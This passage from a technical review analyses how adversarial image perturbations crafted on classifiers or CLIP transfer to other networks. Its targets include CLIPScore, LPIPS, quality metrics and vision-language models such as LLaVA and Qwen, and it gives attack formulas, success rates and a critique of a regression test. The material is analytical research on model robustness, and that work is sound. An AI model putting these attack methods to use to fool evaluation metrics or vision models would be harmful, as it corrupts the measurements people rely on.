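On the larger patches, 20 steps of PGD flipped LPIPS's ranking on 635 of 1,184 items. Among the other metrics, only the VGG version of LPIPS flipped on more than a tenth of those 635. Patch size may not be the only reason for the lower rates, because this test also used different photographs and distortions. The other metrics' distances moved in the wrong direction, but rarely far enough to reverse the order. Even shifts too small to cause a flip could bias an LPIPS average over thousands of images.

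Ghildyal and Liu also attacked AlexNet LPIPS without gradients. They searched for a single pixel to change using only the resulting LPIPS distances, and flipped 82 percent of the metric's correct judgments on the small patches. Someone attacking a classifier wouldn't normally consult those distances, so the transferred attacks are closer to the canoe case.

### Between quality metrics

A reference-free quality metric uses only the picture itself to predict how people would rate its technical quality. Attacks seem to transfer less readily between such metrics than between classifiers. In *Cross-Modal Transferable Image-to-Video Attack on Video Quality Metrics*, Gotin, Shumitskaya and colleagues cite a 2022 attack that fooled four quality metrics directly but whose images did not transfer well to other metrics. They suggest that quality metrics rely on details of texture and noise, which differ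 from model to model, whereas classifiers mostly respond to what a picture shows.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEGA*, tried to improve transfer by removing the peculiarities of any single model's gradient. Their attack adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient of a source metric's score, and repeats this for several noisy copies and several source metrics. The average is

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \nabla f_k(x + \sigma u_{k,i})$$

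where $f_1, \dots, f_K$ are the source metrics, each $u_{k,i}$ is a random noise pattern, σ sets the strength of the noise and $m$ is the number of copies per metric. The main experiments used three source metrics and ten copies each. The attack then takes one step in the direction of the average's sign. It skips pixels where the average gradient is weak or where a change would be easy to see.

Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on how far this average can be from the gradient of the target metric $h$:

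$$\|\hat{g}(x) - \nabla h(x)\| \le \left(L\sigma + \frac{C}{\sigma}\right)\mathbb{E}\|u\|$$

$L$ describes how quickly the target's gradient changes across nearby images, and $C$ is the largest gap between the scores of a source metric and the target. The second term is large when there is little noise, because two metrics can give similar scores and still have very different gradients. More noise shrinks this term but increases the first, because the average blurs out real features of the target. The experiments showed the same trade-off. With DBCNN as the target, the attack did the most damage at a noise strength of 10 brightness levels and less at 5 or 25.

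The limit is too loose to predict the size of an effect, because its last factor is roughly the square root of the number of pixel values, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The argument still explains why transfer is plausible between two metrics that estimate the same thing. But a classifier's loss and CLIPScore measure different things, so there is no reason to expect a small $C$, and the argument offers little support for transfer between them.

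The main experiments used three convolutional metrics (HyperIQA, DBCNN and LinearityIQA) and LIQE, a transformer-based metric that uses CLIP. Liu and colleagues attacked each metric using the other three as sources, changing pixels by up to about 8 levels. The attack pushed scores above 50 (out of 100) down and lower scores up. Liu and colleagues measured the average absolute change in score and the rank correlation between scores before and after the attack, where 1 means the order stayed the same.

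On two collections of photographs, LIQE's scores moved by 15.1 and 22.1 points, while the rank correlations stayed at 0.83 and 0.81. DBCNN's scores moved less, by 10.5 and 14.1 points, but its rankings changed more, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.58. A shift that affects all attacked images equally doesn't change how they rank against one another. It can determine the result when attacked images are compared with unattacked ones, such as when checking whether adversarial canoes still match their text as well as ordinary ones.

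Two features of the experiment make the shifts harder to interpret. First, the changes to the images were sometimes visible. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the attacked images scored 0.84 to 0.88 on average. A quality metric should give a lower score to a picture with visible noise, so part of the fall among high-scoring images may be correct, but the rise among low-scoring images can't be. Second, the attack used the target's own score to decide whether to raise or lower it, which an attacker working only from other models could not do.

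Transfer was limited and irregular. SEGA moved LinearityIQA's scores by 17.9 points on one collection and 5.2 on the other. On the second collection, one-step FGSM crafted on LinearityIQA moved LIQE's scores by 24.9 points, more than SEGA did. Averaging the FGSM perturbations from all three source metrics reduced the shift in LIQE's scores to 3.3 points. The 2022 attack that Gotin and colleagues mention moved scores by only 2.5 to 8 points even with the best source metric for each target, and rank correlations stayed above 0.92. An attacker who could not test the results on the target would have had trouble choosing the right source.

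Gotin and colleagues attacked three video quality metrics without using the metrics' gradients. Their attack slightly changes each frame to make an image quality metric's internal features as different as possible from those of the original frame. It can do the same with the output of CLIP's image network. They used about ten short videos and attack strengths from 1 to 50 brightness levels. A sound metric should give lower scores as the damage increases, so they measured how closely the scores followed a steadily falling line.

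For the video metric VSFA, the rank correlation with this line was 0.80 when the attack used only an image quality metric. Adding CLIP to the attack reduced it to 0.43, and adding a term that keeps the perturbation steady from frame to frame reduced it to 0.35. This suggests that CLIP responds to some of the same image features as a video quality metric. However, the measure gives little information about the size of the errors, and the strongest attacks were plainly visible. The measure also ignores the sign of the correlation, so a metric whose scores rose steadily with the damage would count as unharmed, even though that would be the worst possible error.

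If Gotin and colleagues are right about why attacks transfer poorly between quality metrics, attacks on a classifier may transfer better to CLIPScore, because classifiers and CLIPScore both depend mainly on what a picture shows. It is less clear how well these attacks would transfer to CLIP-IQA, which uses the same kind of network as CLIPScore but measures quality, and so may depend on different features of the embedding.

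### From ImageNet classifiers into CLIP

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested CLIP with perturbations made for image classifiers, the kind of transfer that matters for the canoe picture. They studied *universal perturbations*, single patterns that an attacker adds unchanged to every image. Their own attack, X-Transfer, crafts such a pattern on many CLIP encoders at once and limits the change to 12 brightness levels. They compared it with other researchers' published patterns, some crafted on classifiers and some on CLIP.

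Each pattern was tested on nine CLIP encoders that X-Transfer had not used, including ViT-B/32, the default in CLIPScore. The encoders had to choose the right label for an image, or match images and captions from MSCOCO. The table gives the share of original accuracy lost, averaged over the nine encoders. For example, a fall from 70 to 51 percent is a loss of 19/70, or about 27 percent.

| Pattern crafted on | ImageNet labels | Finding the caption | Finding the image |
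|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet classifier | 27.0 | 34.9 | 26.5 |
| ResNet-152 classifier | 23.6 | 30.7 | 23.0 |
| Several classifiers | 30.9 | 42.5 | 34.1 |
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 | 34.1 | 40.2 | 32.8 |
| Pool of 64 CLIP encoders | 63.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |

Patterns from ordinary classifiers thus removed about a quarter to a third of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet labels, although neither the classifiers nor the attacks involved captions. The best classifier pattern was nearly as effective as the one crafted on CLIP with ViT-B/16. The damage depended heavily on the images. The same classifier pattern removed 79 percent of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has tiny images, but 26 percent on STL-10, which has larger ones.

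These results are good evidence that attacks on classifiers can disturb CLIP, but they can't be converted directly into changes in CLIPScore. Accuracy depends on which text has the highest cosine with the image, whereas CLIPScore depends on the cosine with one given text. Suppose the canoe picture has a cosine of 0.30 with "canoe" and 0.29 with "kayak". If an attack lowers the first to 0.285, CLIP picks the wrong label and the CLIPScore for "canoe" falls by about 0.04. If the attack instead raises the second to 0.31, CLIP makes the same mistake but the CLIPScore for "canoe" doesn't change. An attack could also lower the cosines with all texts equally, which would reduce every CLIPScore without causing any new mistakes.

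The patterns also differ from the canoe attack. A universal pattern has to work on thousands of images, which favours features that many networks use. An attack on a single image is less constrained, but it may exploit quirks of the one classifier it was made for, so it is unclear whether the canoe attack would disturb CLIP more or less than these patterns did. Attacks don't always transfer well even between CLIP encoders. One published pattern crafted on CLIP reduced the nine encoders' accuracy on ImageNet labels by only 2.5 percent.

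The classifier patterns had a weaker effect on systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. Huang and colleagues had four such systems write captions for MSCOCO images and scored the captions by their similarity to human-written ones. The pattern crafted on several classifiers reduced these scores by 10 to 19 percent, compared with losses of 34 to 43 percent in CLIP's matching of MSCOCO images and captions. The measures differ, so the comparison is approximate.

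### From CLIP into classifiers

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in the opposite direction, from CLIP to other networks. The attack, UnivIntruder, uses one public CLIP model to create a universal pattern that makes those networks assign a label the attacker chooses. The attacker needs the list of possible labels and some public images, but not access to the target model or its training data.

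A simple version would push each image's embedding towards the text embedding of the chosen label. Xu and colleagues compare directions of change instead. Write $E_I$ and $E_T$ for CLIP's image and text networks, $x$ for an image with label $y$, $\hat{x}$ for the attacked image and $y_t$ for the chosen label. The attack makes two differences point the same way:

$$E_I(\hat{x}) - E_I(x) \quad \text{and} \quad E_T(y_t) - E_T(y)$$

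If the image shows a dog and the chosen label is "canoe", the change in the image embedding should resemble the change in the text embedding from "dog" to "canoe". Using these differences removes much of what is peculiar to the public images. The attack also keeps the change as unlike the directions towards other labels as possible. At each step it randomly rotates, rescales and shifts the attacked images so that the pattern can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

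Across 85 models, UnivIntruder succeeded in up to 85.1 percent of attacks on ImageNet and up to 99.4 percent on CIFAR-10. It also fooled image search engines in up to 84 percent of cases. These are best cases, but the rates are high for an attack that must produce one particular label, which is harder than causing any error at all. The results suggest that CLIP and ordinary classifiers share features that an attack can exploit.

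For small perturbations, this is also relevant to attacks made on classifiers and scored by CLIP, because the angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever model the attacker uses. But the size of the effect also depends on the length of the target's gradient, which can differ greatly between CLIP and a classifier. UnivIntruder was designed to find patterns that many networks respond to. An attacker who only wants to fool a ResNet has no reason to look for such patterns and may not find them.

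### How much the architecture explains

Huang and colleagues found that attacks crafted on CLIP encoders with convolutional networks did poorly against CLIP encoders with vision transformers, while attacks crafted on transformers could transfer to convolutional networks. The clearest comparison is between two patterns made with the same method and the same collection of images. The pattern from CLIP with ResNet-50 reduced the nine encoders' accuracy on ImageNet labels by 13.8 percent, and the pattern from CLIP with ViT-B/16 reduced it by 34.1 percent. When a second method was used, the reductions were 17.8 percent with a pattern from a ResNet-101 and 40.4 percent with one from ViT-B/16.

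Both methods thus did more than twice as much damage when the surrogate was a transformer. Some of this gap reflects the choice of targets, since seven of the nine encoders are also transformers. The two surrogates, one ResNet and one ViT, also differ in accuracy and in sensitivity to small changes, so comparing them can't separate the effect of architecture from these other differences.

Patterns crafted on the convolutional classifiers GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 did more damage to CLIP than patterns crafted on CLIP's own convolutional encoders, even though the classifiers had learned from labels, not captions. The two sets of patterns came from different attack methods, which may explain the gap. Still, the comparison shows that a surrogate can affect CLIP without sharing its architecture or training, and that the attack method can matter as much as either.

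The results for distance metrics are similar. The three standard versions of LPIPS have different architectures, but all use networks trained on ImageNet labels. Twenty steps of PGD on the AlexNet version flipped 35 percent of the VGG version's judgments and 26 percent of the SqueezeNet version's. The same attack flipped 15 percent of the judgments of SwinIQA, which is transformer-based. Its architecture could explain the lower rate, but it was also designed for a different task, judging compressed images. ST-LPIPS flipped on only 8 percent even with an AlexNet backbone, which suggests that the type of network isn't decisive.

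The experiments with quality metrics can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Liu and colleagues explain the smaller damage to LIQE's rankings by the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. But LIQE is also the only one of the four metrics that uses CLIP, so its different training could also be the reason. LIQE's scores moved by more points than DBCNN's on both collections, which doesn't suggest that the transformer protected it.

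Using more surrogates helped more reliably than choosing a particular type. Averaged over eight image collections, X-Transfer's pattern reduced the nine encoders' accuracy by 48.4 percent when it was built using one CLIP encoder, 69.2 percent with a pool of 16 and 75.6 percent with a pool of 64. At each step, the attack uses only part of the pool, giving priority to encoders that the current pattern fools least and those it has rarely tried. Choosing encoders at random from the pool of 16 still gave a reduction of 66.9 percent, so the pool's variety accounted for most of the gain.

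The encoders that X-Transfer chose most often from the largest pool were mainly transformers, trained on a range of datasets. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that variety in training data matters too. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the attack picks encoders for being hard to fool, and large transformers trained on a lot of data tend to be hard to fool anyway.

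CLIPScore's default network is a transformer. If the asymmetry also holds when the surrogate is an ImageNet classifier, then for images like the canoe picture, attacks crafted on a ViT-B/16 classifier should disturb CLIPScore more than equally strong attacks crafted on ResNet50.

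## The 2025 regression test on surrogate architecture

Hu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) came close to testing this prediction. They checked whether the CLIPScores of their attacked images depended on the type of classifier used in the attack. The scores differed between images made with a ViT-B/16 classifier and images made with convolutional ones, while the LPIPS distances did not clearly differ. They concluded that the attack had transferred to CLIPScore. The test appears in a short appendix to a paper about making stronger attacks, and the strength of its evidence depends on how they made the images.

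### How the attack makes an image

The attack cannot access the target model or directly check what an image shows, so it relies on the image generator alone to preserve the content. If the attacked image stays close to what the generator would have produced without the attack, it should still show a canoe.

The generator removes noise in 100 steps, and the first quarter of them run as usual. The process then splits into two copies. One continues undisturbed and becomes the exemplar. In the other, the attack adjusts the unfinished image before each remaining step:

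$$x_{t-1} = f\Big(\arg\max_{x'_t}\; \ell\big(M(g(x'_t))\big)\Big), \qquad \|x'_t - \bar{x}_t\|_2 < \varepsilon$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished image with $t$ steps left, $f$ is one ordinary denoising step, and $M$ is the surrogate. The loss ℓ is high when the surrogate favours a wrong label. $\bar{x}_t$ is the exemplar at the same stage, and the attacked copy must stay within ε of it.

The look-ahead function $g$ produces a rough version of the finished image in at most four large steps, and the surrogate classifies that version instead of the unfinished image. The unfinished image is still partly noise, so a classifier's gradient on it is unreliable, and later denoising may undo the attack's changes.

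Hu and colleagues measured the benefit of the look-ahead with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 43.3 percent of images, averaged over six classifiers. With up to four look-ahead steps, it succeeded on 60.1 percent, while the LPIPS distance from the exemplar fell from 0.055 to 0.047. Larger changes to the images therefore can't explain why the attack fooled other networks more often.

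The attack's stopping rule affects the scores. The attack usually stops adjusting a step once the surrogate's confidence in every correct label is below 10 percent. A surrogate that is easy to fool therefore needs less change, so the same ε can produce different amounts of change with different surrogates.

Second, the attack has more freedom near the edges of the image, because the text guides the generator there at only a tenth of its strength elsewhere. This border is one-sixteenth of the image wide on each side and covers about 23 percent of the area. CLIPScore measures the whole image, so an odd background could lower the score even if the canoe is intact. At the end, the method replaces the exemplar's border with an average of the two copies' borders. That makes the exemplar more like the attacked image and probably reduces the LPIPS distance between them.

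### The surrogates, labels and budgets

The experiments used four surrogate settings, all based on ImageNet classifiers. Three were the plain networks ResNet50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16. The fourth was ResNet50 with DeCoWA, which randomly warps the image before passing it to the surrogate and should help the attack transfer.

Each surrogate was used to attack images in two tasks. In the first, an attack succeeded if a classifier chose any wrong label out of ImageNet's 1,000. Hu and colleagues considered this too easy, since changing "great white shark" to "tiger shark" would count as a success. For the second task, they used WordNet, a database of how words relate in meaning, to group labels into 39 broader categories, which they call *abstracted labels*. The "boat" category contains six ImageNet labels and "dog" contains 118. An attack on an image of a canoe succeeded only if the classifier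 chose a label outside the boat category.

The budgets were 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 for the ImageNet labels and 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 for the abstracted ones. A larger budget made the attack stronger but the change more visible. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, raising the budget from 2 to 4 on the abstracted labels increased the average LPIPS distance from 0.030 to 0.070 and the success rate on Swin-B, another transformer classifier, from 40.8 to 59.7 percent. Across surrogates and targets, the success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the LPIPS distance.

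Some of the changes affected the objects themselves. Hu and colleagues point out a castle with a blurred top at a budget of 3 and a ship with a blurry mast at a budget of 4. A low CLIPScore at the larger budgets is therefore weaker evidence of an error in the metric.

### What the regressions tested

For the test on CLIPScore, Hu and colleagues used 16 rounds of generation for each task. They don't list the rounds, but the 16 are probably four surrogate settings with four budgets each. If so, ViT-B/16 was the surrogate in four rounds and a convolutional network in the other twelve.

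They scored the images with CLIP ViT-B/32, the default network in CLIPScore. For the ImageNet labels the text was the label itself, such as "canoe". For the abstracted labels it was the group followed by the label, such as "boat, canoe". They then fitted a linear regression with a single explanatory factor, whether the surrogate was ViT-B/16. In standard notation,

$$s_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_i + e_i$$

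where $s_i$ is a CLIPScore, $z_i$ is 1 if the surrogate was ViT-B/16 and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is whatever the factor leaves unexplained. With only one yes-or-no factor, the regression compares two averages. The estimate of $\beta_0$ is the average score with a convolutional surrogate, and the estimate of $\beta_1$ is the amount by which the ViT-B/16 average differs from it. If the averages were 0.75 and 0.73, for example, $\beta_1$ would be −0.02.

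Hu and colleagues tested the hypothesis that CLIPScore is independent of the choice of surrogate, which would make the true $\beta_1$ zero. The *p-value* is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis and the regression's other assumptions hold. Hu and colleagues rejected the hypothesis with p below 0.02. They plot the results for each task and for both tasks together, but don't say in the text whether p is below 0.02 for each task alone.

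A second regression used the same factor, whether the surrogate was ViT-B/16, to explain the AlexNet-based LPIPS distance between each attacked image and its exemplar. The p-value was high, so the regression gave no good evidence that the distance depended on this factor.

The written account doesn't give the exact p-values or the size and direction of the difference in CLIPScore. The direction is especially important. If the attack turned CLIP's image embedding away from the word "canoe", the images made with ViT-B/16 should have lower scores than the others. Higher scores would also show a dependence on the surrogate but would need a different explanation. The size matters too, because a large enough sample can produce a small p-value for a difference too small to matter in practice to anyone using the score.

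### The inference from a shared architecture

Hu and colleagues attribute the result to the vision-transformer design that ViT-B/16 shares with the network in CLIPScore, although the two differ in configuration and training. They conclude that "the transfer attack has affected the evaluation of semantic similarity metrics".

The paper's confidence in this conclusion varies. The appendix presents the test as a search for a "clue", and its title mentions only "potential" transfer. But a caption in the same appendix states with high confidence that transfer affects the CLIP score, and another appendix treats the weakness of reference-free evaluation as already shown by the experiments. The more cautious wording fits the test better, because the test detected a difference between groups of images, and the attack's effect on the scoring network is one possible cause.

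The LPIPS result helps rule out another cause, that attacks on ViT-B/16 simply changed the pictures more. If they had, both CLIPScore and LPIPS should depend on the surrogate. At a budget of 2.5 on the abstracted labels, the average LPIPS distance was 0.039 with ViT-B/16, compared with 0.033 for ResNet50, 0.036 for ConvNeXt-T and 0.048 for ResNet50 with DeCoWA. ViT-B/16 falls within the range of the others, which is consistent with the high p-value.

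LPIPS measures how much an image changed, not how well it still fits its text. Adding fog to the background could give a larger LPIPS distance than a small change to the bow that makes a canoe look like a different kind of boat. Two surrogates could therefore produce the same average distance but damage the content by different amounts.

SD-NAE, a rival attack in the same experiments, illustrates this difficulty. It fools the surrogate by altering the numbers that represent the text, which often changes the whole picture. Its average LPIPS distance on the abstracted labels was about 0.30, and Hu and colleagues suggest that its success on other classifiers may come from changes in what the images show. Their own attack changes images far less, but such changes could still account for some of its effect on CLIPScore.

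They also expected other metrics to be vulnerable. They chose not to rely on two common measures of generated images, Fréchet Inception Distance and Inception Score, partly because an attack might affect the networks these measures use. They think the problem will be hard to solve inside a scoring network, which is one reason they compare each image with an exemplar instead.

### Success rates on other classifiers

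The success rates give little support to another possible explanation, that the images made with ViT-B/16 differ in CLIPScore because attacks on that surrogate are stronger in general. The table shows these rates for the abstracted labels at a budget of 2.5. Each rate counts only images whose exemplar the target classified correctly, which excludes objects that the target couldn't recognise in the first place.

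| Surrogate | ResNet50 | ResNet152 | InceptionV3 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 97.2 | 55.8 | 42.2 | 38.1 | 29.6 | 24.6 | 47.9 |
| ResNet50 with DeCoWA | 91.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 43.1 | 39.3 | 57.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50.0 | 53.3 | 49.2 | 99.2 | 46.4 | 46.2 | 57.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 42.2 | 49.2 | 99.4 | 47.2 | 55.4 |

ViT-B/16 averaged 55.4 percent, slightly below the 57.4 percent of both ConvNeXt-T and ResNet50 with DeCoWA, and only plain ResNet50 did clearly worse. These averages include the surrogate itself as a target, where success is nearly certain, but excluding it does not put ViT-B/16 first. The order was similar on the ImageNet labels, with 75.8 percent for ConvNeXt-T and for ResNet50 with DeCoWA, 69.7 percent for ViT-B/16, and 62.0 percent for plain ResNet50. If CLIPScore had simply followed overall attack strength,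 ViT-B/16, the transformer surrogate, would not have stood out.

This supports Hu and colleagues' explanation, because it leaves more room for something specific to transformers. The rates on individual targets support it less. Among the targets that never served as surrogates, Swin-B is the only transformer, so it is the closest substitute in the table for CLIPScore's network. Attacks from ViT-B/16 fooled it on 47.2 percent of images and attacks from ConvNeXt-T on 46.2 percent. On the ImageNet labels, attacks from ConvNeXt-T did better, with 69.4 percent against 64.4 percent for ViT-B/16.

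The convolutional surrogate ConvNeXt-T thus fooled Swin-B about as often as another transformer did. The gap was larger between ConvNeXt-T and plain ResNet50, which fooled Swin-B on only 24.6 percent of the images with abstracted labels. The regression puts both convolutional surrogates in the same group. Swin-B isn't a perfect substitute for ViT-B/16 or CLIP ViT-B/32, because it applies attention within small windows of the image, while they apply it across all patches. Transfer between those two could be stronger than the Swin-B figures suggest.

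The reported accuracies also imply that ResNet152 put at most about 65 percent of the unattacked exemplars made alongside the ViT-B/16 images into the correct group. The rest were either unclear pictures or clear ones that the classifier got wrong. Some attacked images may therefore have low CLIPScores simply because the generator produced a poor picture of a canoe.

Attacks crafted on other classifiers fooled InceptionV3 on 42 to 53 percent of images. The two measures that Hu and colleagues avoided normally use an Inception network, so these rates make their concern reasonable. The rates count only wrong labels, though, and don't show how far either measure would move.

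The attack was also fairly resistant to ordinary image processing. After JPEG compression at quality 75, it still fooled its own surrogate more than 80 percent of the time in every setting. Saving the images as JPEGs before scoring them would probably not remove the attack's effect on another network either, although compression could weaken a transferred attack more than one on the surrogate.

The CLIP-IQA quality scores also show no sign of an effect from the transformer surrogate. Hu and colleagues computed them with CLIP ViT-B/16, which uses the same patch size as the ViT-B/16 classifier. On the abstracted labels at a budget of 2.5, the average was 0.814 with the transformer surrogate and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the others. On the ImageNet labels, the transformer's average was 0.815, again within or very close to the range of the convolutional surrogates. An attack that made CLIP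 rate the pictures as worse should have lowered these scores, but an attack could move the embedding away from "canoe" without moving it closer to CLIP-IQA's "bad photo" prompt.

### A convolutional attack that fooled CLIPScore's network

A smaller experiment in the same paper provides more direct evidence that such images can fool CLIP. The surrogate was itself a CLIP model, with a ResNet50 image network and DeCoWA, and the generator was a different version of Stable Diffusion. The target models classified each picture as a police car, ambulance, taxi or school bus. One of the targets was CLIP ViT-B/32, whose gradients the attack did not use. The table gives the success rates in percent.

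| Target | No look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (the surrogate) | 77.5 | 97.5 |
| CLIP RN101 | 27.5 | 57.5 |
| CLIP RN50x4 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| CLIP RN50x16 | 11.1 | 27.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 12.5 | 40.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 10.5 | 47.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.2 | 35.1 |

The attack fooled CLIP ViT-B/32 in 40.0 percent of cases with the look-ahead step and in 12.5 percent without it. So an attack on a different model can make CLIPScore's default network misread a generated image. LLaVA and Qwen, which combine an image encoder with a language model, also gave wrong answers, though the attack fooled LLaVA less often than it fooled any of the CLIP models.

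Transfer doesn't depend on a shared architecture, because the attack used a convolutional network as its surrogate and still fooled both transformers. It fooled them more often than it fooled RN50x16, a larger convolutional network from the same family as the surrogate. RN101 and RN50x4 were easier targets than either transformer, so a similar design may help, but it doesn't ensure a high transfer rate.

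The surrogate and CLIP ViT-B/32 also both learned to match images with captions. In the regression, by contrast, the classifier and the scoring network share a general design but learned different tasks. The experiment with the four vehicles therefore shows that attacks can transfer between CLIP models of different designs, but it can't confirm that an attack on an ImageNet transformer also transfers.

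The sample also appears to be small, since the percentages fit totals of 36 to 40 images per target. The totals would vary because the rate counts only images with a correctly classified exemplar. For CLIP ViT-B/32, 40.0 and 12.5 percent would be 16 and 5 images out of 40. At that sample size, the uncertainty range for a rate of 40 percent is roughly 26 to 55 percent. The gain from the look-ahead is still convincing because it is large and the success rate rose on every target, but the difference between the two transformers is too small to interpret.

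A success rate of 40 percent also does not mean that CLIPScore would fall on 40 percent of the images. As with the canoe and the kayak, an attack on a picture of a taxi could succeed by raising the picture's similarity to "police car" and leave the CLIPScore for "taxi" almost unchanged.

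## What a regression on surrogate architecture can show

Hu and colleagues give the CLIPScores behind their regression only as plots, but they list the average LPIPS and CLIP-IQA scores for every surrogate and budget, so anyone can run the same regression on those two metrics. The results indicate how much the test could detect with these four surrogate settings. They also show why its low p-value for CLIPScore and its high one for LPIPS can't establish whether the attack transferred.

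### A difference between two averages

Hu and colleagues' regression, $s_i = a + b\,z_i + e_i$, compares the average score for the transformer surrogate ($z_i = 1$) with the average for the convolutional ones ($z_i = 0$). Averages appear because the regression minimises the sum of the squared errors, and the single prediction that does this for any group is the group's average. So

$$\hat{b} = \bar{s}_{\text{ViT}} - \bar{s}_{\text{conv}}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat{b}) = \hat{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{ViT}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{conv}}}}$$

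The *standard error* (SE) estimates how much $\hat{b}$ would vary by chance if someone repeated the study. It depends on the number of scores in each group, $n$, and on $\hat{\sigma}$, the typical distance of a score from its group's average. The p-value comes from *t*, the ratio of $\hat{b}$ to its standard error.

The size of the difference implied by a p-value below 0.02 depends on whether each score in the CLIPScore regression belongs to a round of generation or to a single image. If each score is the average of one round, so that one task supplies 16 scores, a p-value below 0.02 requires a *t* of at least 2.62 in either direction. The type of surrogate must then account for about a third of the variation between rounds, which would be a substantial effect.

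If each image counts as a separate score, the effect could be trivially small. Hu and colleagues generated six images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels in each of 16 rounds, or 96,000 images in total. If their CLIPScores had a standard deviation of 0.08 (an invented figure), the standard error would be about 0.0006, and a difference of 0.0014 would give p below 0.02.

### The LPIPS result

The table gives the average LPIPS distance between the attacked images and their exemplars on the abstracted labels, at each of the four budgets.

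| Surrogate | ε = 2 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.0473 |
| ResNet50 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.0400 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.0435 |
| ResNet50 with DeCoWA | 0.035 | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.086 | 0.0573 |

The four ViT-B/16 values average 0.0473 and the other twelve average 0.0469, so the estimate of $b$ is about 0.0003, with a standard error of 0.0102. The p-value is about 0.97, which is consistent with the high value that Hu and colleagues report.

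The estimate is close to zero but very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.022 to +0.022, while the average LPIPS distance is 0.047. Using a transformer as the surrogate could therefore raise or lower that distance by nearly half without the regression detecting it.

Most of the imprecision comes from leaving the budget out of the regression. Average distances more than double between the smallest budget and the largest. This accounts for 83 percent of the variation among the 16 values, and the regression treats all of it as error. Adding the budget as a second factor cuts the standard error to 0.0048. The estimate stays at 0.0003 because every surrogate was used at all four budgets.

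The comparison group causes a separate problem. The estimate of $b$ is the average of three differences that nearly cancel because they point in different directions. On average, ViT-B/16 gave distances 0.0073 higher than plain ResNet50, 0.0038 higher than ConvNeXt-T, and 0.0100 lower than ResNet50 with DeCoWA.

The distance was higher with ViT-B/16 than with plain ResNet50 at every budget, by 0.005, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.010. It was also higher than with ConvNeXt-T, by 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.006. Hu and colleagues repeated the generation with six random seeds, and the averages for these three surrogates had a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.002 across seeds. The gap between ViT-B/16 and ResNet50 is clearly larger than that. It also appears on the ImageNet labels, where it was 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007 at budgets of 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

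LPIPS is a neural metric, so a larger distance could come from the attack's effect on AlexNet, the network it uses here, rather than from a larger change to the image. MS-SSIM helps check this because it compares local brightness, contrast and structure at several scales without a neural network. A score of 1 means the images are identical. On the abstracted labels, ViT-B/16 averaged 0.947, compared with 0.951 for plain ResNet50 and 0.949 for ConvNeXt-T, and it scored below both at every budget. The attack on ViT-B/16 seems to have changed the images slightly more than the attacks on the two plain convolutional networks.

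This weakens the LPIPS regression as evidence that images changed by the same amount for all surrogates. But the amount of change still doesn't explain the CLIPScore result well, because the DeCoWA images changed most. If CLIPScore simply fell as images changed more, the DeCoWA images should have the lowest scores, and the ViT-B/16 average should be close to the average of the other three. Comparing the average CLIPScore for each surrogate would test this.

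The four averages can also show whether an apparent effect of architecture comes from DeCoWA. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average CLIPScore is 0.735 each for ViT-B/16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T, and 0.715 for ResNet50 with DeCoWA. The convolutional average is then 0.728, and the regression estimates that a transformer surrogate raises CLIPScore by about 0.007. With enough images, the p-value for that estimate would be tiny, even though the whole difference comes from DeCoWA's warping.

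### Testing for no difference

An ordinary test checks whether the data contradict the hypothesis that there is no difference. A high p-value means that they don't, which can happen because the difference is small or because the test is too imprecise to detect it. Showing that a difference is small requires an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data contradict the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as a chosen threshold.

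The researcher first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the smallest difference that would matter. The researcher then tests two hypotheses, that the true difference is at least $\Delta$ and that it is at most $-\Delta$. If the test rejects both at the 5 percent level, the difference probably lies inside the margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval for $b$ lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

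For LPIPS, a reasonable margin might be 0.005, about a tenth of the average distance and about half the change from a budget of 2 to one of 2.5. The 90 percent interval from the simple regression runs from −0.018 to +0.018, well beyond that margin, so the test fails. Including the budget narrows the interval to between −0.008 and +0.009, but the test still fails. The data can't establish that LPIPS is independent of the surrogate, even though the estimated difference is almost zero.

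The margin $\Delta$ should depend on how the LPIPS result will be used. If it is meant to rule out a real change in the images as the cause of lower CLIPScores, $\Delta$ should be the change in LPIPS that normally accompanies a CLIPScore drop of the observed size. One could estimate this by making harmless changes to the exemplars, such as slight blurring or a new background, and measuring how much each metric changes.

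### A low p-value beside a high one

Using regression, Hu and colleagues found a dependence on the surrogate for CLIPScore but not for LPIPS, and their argument relies on this contrast. But comparing two separate p-values doesn't test whether the surrogate affects CLIPScore more than LPIPS.

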